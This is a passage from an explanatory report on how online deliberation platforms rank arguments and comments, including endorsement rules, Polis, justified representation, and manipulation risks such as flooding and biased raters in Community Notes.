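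The rule doesn't check whether one argument really undermines another, though participants can dispute a link. In the example, the claimed rebuttal earns 4.5 points even though a reduction in crashes doesn't answer a complaint about noise. A judge model would probably have given this attack a low score.

### What the simulation found

Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulation runs in which all the voters were software agents. Each agent tended to endorse arguments whose wording resembled its own position. The simulation did not model boredom or changes of opinion, so the results show how the rule behaves under these assumptions, not how well it would serve real people.

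In the standard set-up, 1,000 agents voted one after another, and each saw a slate of up to 20 arguments per side. Half endorsed an argument from their slate, a tenth wrote a new one, and the rest voted without citing anything. The main measure, coverage, was the share of each side's reasons that appeared on the slate. For comparison, a second method read the labels and repeatedly picked the argument that added the most new reasons. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the simulator, notes that finding the best possible slate is computationally hard. In these runs, however, the label-reading method covered every reason available when each agent voted, so no method could have done better.

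The endorsement rule's coverage of all the reasons raised by the end of the poll was 0.806, and the ceiling was 0.837. Most of the missing reasons had not yet been raised when the early agents voted. Syed and colleagues conclude that even an unrestricted ranker could raise coverage by only about 0.03.

That conclusion depends on a large slate. Each side had about 50 arguments, and agents saw around two-fifths of them. With five arguments per side, the rule's coverage was only about 0.45. Each argument carried two to five of the 30 possible reasons, so five well-chosen ones could in principle cover 25, or 0.83. Syed and colleagues don't report a ceiling for this case, but ranking without reading the arguments could lower coverage by much more than 0.03 on a short slate. Coverage also counts weak and strong statements of a reason equally, so it can't measure what ranking by argument quality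 would add.

When every submission gave genuine reasons, random selection did almost as well as the rule, with average coverage of 0.8181 against 0.8205. Coverage does not depend on the order of the slate, and these runs had no bad arguments to avoid. The rule did slightly better for an agent who read only the first five arguments, at 0.474 against 0.448 for random selection.

Ranking by endorsements had a clearer advantage when 70% of new submissions gave no genuine reason for their side. Its coverage was then 0.576, compared with 0.510 for a random slate. But this result depends on the agents' preference for genuine arguments, which received 11 endorsements on average, compared with 1.4 for submissions without reasons. The advantage disappears if real people endorse slogans as readily as reasons. Syed and colleagues think the most valuable next step is to measure whether people do this.

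They also report that the rule's slates had 76% of the maximum possible endorsements for their size, compared with 49% for random slates. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule ranks arguments mainly by their endorsements.

### Flooding the poll

A group can try to fill the slate by repeatedly submitting the same reasons and linking each copy to a popular argument. In the night-bus poll, if someone adds an argument that nobody has endorsed and claims that it reinforces the point about stranded workers and rebuts the one about school repairs, the new argument scores 0.5 × (46 + 39) = 42.5 and takes second place.

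As a defence, Syed and colleagues set each link's weight to the number of different people who assert it, divided by the number of voters on the target's side. If 96 people voted for the extension and 78 against, one person's two links would add only 0.5 × (46/96 + 39/78), or 0.49.

The defence also weakens honest replies. If only one person has linked the argument about low demand to the one about stranded workers, its score falls from 51 to about 28.2, back below the argument about school repairs. At least 46 people would have to assert the same link for it to regain first place. So with this defence, the rule is close to a plain count of endorsements unless many people confirm links.

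In the headline results, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34 when a quarter of the agents flooded the poll, or to 0.44 with the defence. The detailed results for an attack of that size are worse, at about 0.22 without the defence and 0.37 with it. The headline figures match the detailed results for smaller groups, of 15% and 20% of the agents. A random slate had coverage of 0.44 when a quarter of the agents attacked, so even the defended rule did worse than chance over the whole slate. For agents who read only the first five arguments, the defended rule did better than the random slate, at 0.32 compared with 0.19.

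Repetition caused most of the drop in coverage. When the attackers wrote just as much but gave varied reasons, coverage fell only to 0.75. Duplicates can also distort structural rankings. Merging them is the obvious remedy, but recognising them requires reading the texts. The label-reading method still covered every available reason during the flood, so not reading probably reduced coverage by more than 0.4 rather than by 0.03. Syed and colleagues point out that the label-reading method achieved this coverage by choosing arguments few agents had endorsed.

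A model could help at the writing stage without breaking their principle. If someone writes an argument that makes the same point as an existing one, the model could point out the match and offer to record an endorsement instead. This would reduce accidental duplication, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who would decline the offer.

### How GRASP compares

GRASP fails Syed and colleagues' locality test and needs a model to read the arguments, but it can meet some of their other criteria. Misra and colleagues call it deterministic, which is true once the organiser has frozen the attack scores. Participants can also control the settings, because anyone can rerun the formula on the same scores with a different β.

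The endorsement rule passes the locality test, since a new argument can push others off the slate but can't change their scores when it arrives. GRASP has the advantage that it can take into account replies to an argument. Under the endorsement rule, a reply to the point about stranded workers may rise to the top of the other side's slate, but the point keeps its 46 endorsements however good the reply is.

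### Early and popular arguments

Endorsements partly measure how many people have seen an argument. In the simulation, for example, agents could endorse only arguments that were on their slate or that they had written. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, warn that the resulting feedback loop can keep mediocre proposals above better ones. They argue that approval counts should lower a proposal's rank only after enough people have looked at it.

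Syed and colleagues save every slate, so an organiser could divide an argument's endorsements by the number of times it appeared. An argument with 12 endorsements from 40 appearances (30%) would then rank above one with 46 from 400 (11.5%). Arguments that have barely appeared would still need some guaranteed exposure.

A large group with similar views can also fill the top of the list. Janssens and Van De Putte give an example with 100 people and 30 proposals. A group of 45 approves ten proposals (x), 35 people approve another ten (y), and 20 approve the last ten (z). The table compares three ways of filling the first five places. The proportional column uses a formula that Grossi describes, in which the first selected proposal that a person approves counts fully, the second half and the third a third.

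| Place | Most approvals | Proportional | Widest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | x |
| 2 | x | y | y |
| 3 | x | x | z |
| 4 | x | z | x |
| 5 | x | y | y |

Sorting by approvals gives all of the first ten places to a group that isn't a majority. Janssens and Van De Putte prefer the widest coverage during a discussion, because a minority should be heard whatever its size. They think proportional lists suit a later stage, when organisers draw up a shortlist for a meeting or a vote.

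Six of the eight platforms surveyed let users sort by approvals. LiquidFeedback does not; its developers replaced approval counts with a proportional method after running into problems. Decidim shows proposals in random order by default while people evaluate them. This gives each proposal the same chance of appearing first, but it removes one way for participants to draw attention to a good idea, and someone's list may start with proposals that hardly anyone supports.

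### Guaranteeing each large group a place

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition called justified representation. If n people express approval and the slate has k comments, then in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same comment, at least one person must approve of a comment on the slate.

In the example with 100 people, a slate of three protects groups of 34 or more, so it could leave out the group of 20. A slate of five protects groups of 20 or more, so it must represent all three groups. The condition is fairly weak because it counts a whole group as represented if one member is satisfied.

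Revel and colleagues tested it on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people each. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments using three scores, first without the condition and then with it. They counted a participant as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the eight.

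| Comments chosen by | Unrepresented, without the condition | Unrepresented, with the condition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| A text classifier for qualities such as reasoning and respect | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The price is the slate's total score without the condition divided by its total score with it, so a price of 1.05 means a loss of about 5%. The classifier's slates already met the condition for all ten questions, so its price of 1.18 comes from Revel and colleagues' approximate method, not from the condition.

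The classifier's slates left the fewest people out to begin with, which is some evidence against the view that models shouldn't read the arguments. But each participant had voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's model had inferred the rest of the approvals. Revel and colleagues suggest that Remesh's model may have predicted more approval for longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher. They also tested the rankings only on existing data, so nobody used the new slates.

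They prove that the condition lowers the total score by a limited amount when opinion is divided into a few groups. If everyone belongs to one of g groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve of, then giving each group one of the k places is enough to satisfy the condition. That leaves k − g places for the highest-scoring comments, so the best total score without the condition is at most k / (k − g) times the best total score with it. With three groups and eight places, the limit is 1.6 times.

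The condition works with any score, so an organiser could also apply it to a structural ranking. The organiser would choose the arguments that best survive objections, while making sure that the slate includes at least one argument approved by a member of each large group. This would partly offset the low structural scores that outnumbered sides tend to get, but the organiser would have to collect approvals as well as attack scores.

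### How Polis chooses comments

Polis also relies on votes instead of reading the text, but it shows each participant one comment at a time to agree with, disagree with or pass on. *Comment Routing*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says that each comment is chosen by a weighted random draw. A comment is more likely to appear if it is new, seems likely to build consensus, or helps to show which opinion group a participant belongs to. It is less likely to appear if many people pass on it. The Project acknowledges that people may pass on expert comments because of their technical language. According to the Project's *Semi Randomly*, any comment that moderators accept can still appear to anyone at any time, so comments submitted late can still be seen.

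Polis finds the opinion groups by treating each participant's votes as a position in space, reducing this space to two dimensions and looking for clusters. Grossi criticises several of these steps. Polis fills in missing votes with the average for that comment, which attributes views to people who never expressed them. Its method for reducing dimensions wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and the clustering can place some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

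Polis then identifies the comments that best characterise each group. According to the Project's *Representative Comments*, Polis estimates how likely a group's members are to agree with a comment by adding 1 to the number who agreed and dividing by the number who voted plus 2. If 30 of the 40 members who voted agreed, the estimate is 31/42, or 0.74. If 10 of the 60 voters outside the group agreed, the estimate for them is 11/62, or 0.18, so members are about four times as likely to agree. The added numbers keep a comment with only one or two votes from looking unanimous.

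People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents Polis's published formula as a good example of explainable ranking. It quotes the founder, Colin Megill, saying that "we own the attention mechanism all the way to the last line of code". But to check why a particular comment appeared, a participant would also need the votes at that moment and a record of the random draw. Polis would fail Syed and colleagues' locality test too, because the weights depend on how everyone has voted. Like the other vote-based methods, it doesn't record whether anyone has answered an objection.

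### Whether a public rule invites manipulation

Publishing a ranking rule could help manipulators exploit it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, offers some evidence on this risk because its code is public. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The algorithm estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's leniency, a shared political leaning and the note's helpfulness. It publishes notes that score high enough on helpfulness without leaning too far to one side.

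In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran this code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published no helpful notes. Its filter removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but by that point the bad raters had shifted the consensus. A coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could also suppress notes they targeted.

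The 12% didn't coordinate or need to know the formula. They gave low ratings to notes they thought were good, which would work equally well against a secret version, so openness didn't create this weakness. Openness did allow outsiders to find it. Truong and colleagues could test only X's version because Facebook and TikTok, which have adopted the same core algorithm, don't give researchers access to theirs.

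Some attacks benefit from knowledge of the ranking rule. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which accounts manipulate Community Notes by faking agreement across party lines, a tactic that makes sense only if they know the algorithm rewards such agreement. The paper says this behaviour is hard to anticipate because nobody has formally described what the algorithm guarantees. It proposes a rule for publishing notes and states the rule's guarantees as axioms, so critics can look for gaps in them.

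Syed and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked. Because a link gains weight when more people assert it, the attackers formed groups in which every member backed one shared argument and its links. Groups of 50 did less damage than attackers working alone, reducing coverage to 0.76 rather than 0.37, because sharing arguments left them with far fewer copies to fill the slate.

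However, coverage misses some kinds of manipulation. In another test, attackers wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most popular one on their side. Coverage hardly changed, so Syed and colleagues call the attack inert. They accept that the attackers' arguments get seen, which may be all a campaigner wants.

These tests also depend on each person having only one account. Someone with a thousand accounts could fake both endorsements and the "different people" who assert a link, whether or not the formula is public. A ranking based only on attack scores would be unaffected by fake endorsements but still vulnerable to fake submissions. Many consultations let anyone respond without proving who they are, so an organiser who wants to rank by endorsements would have to add identity checks, which could discourage some people from taking part.
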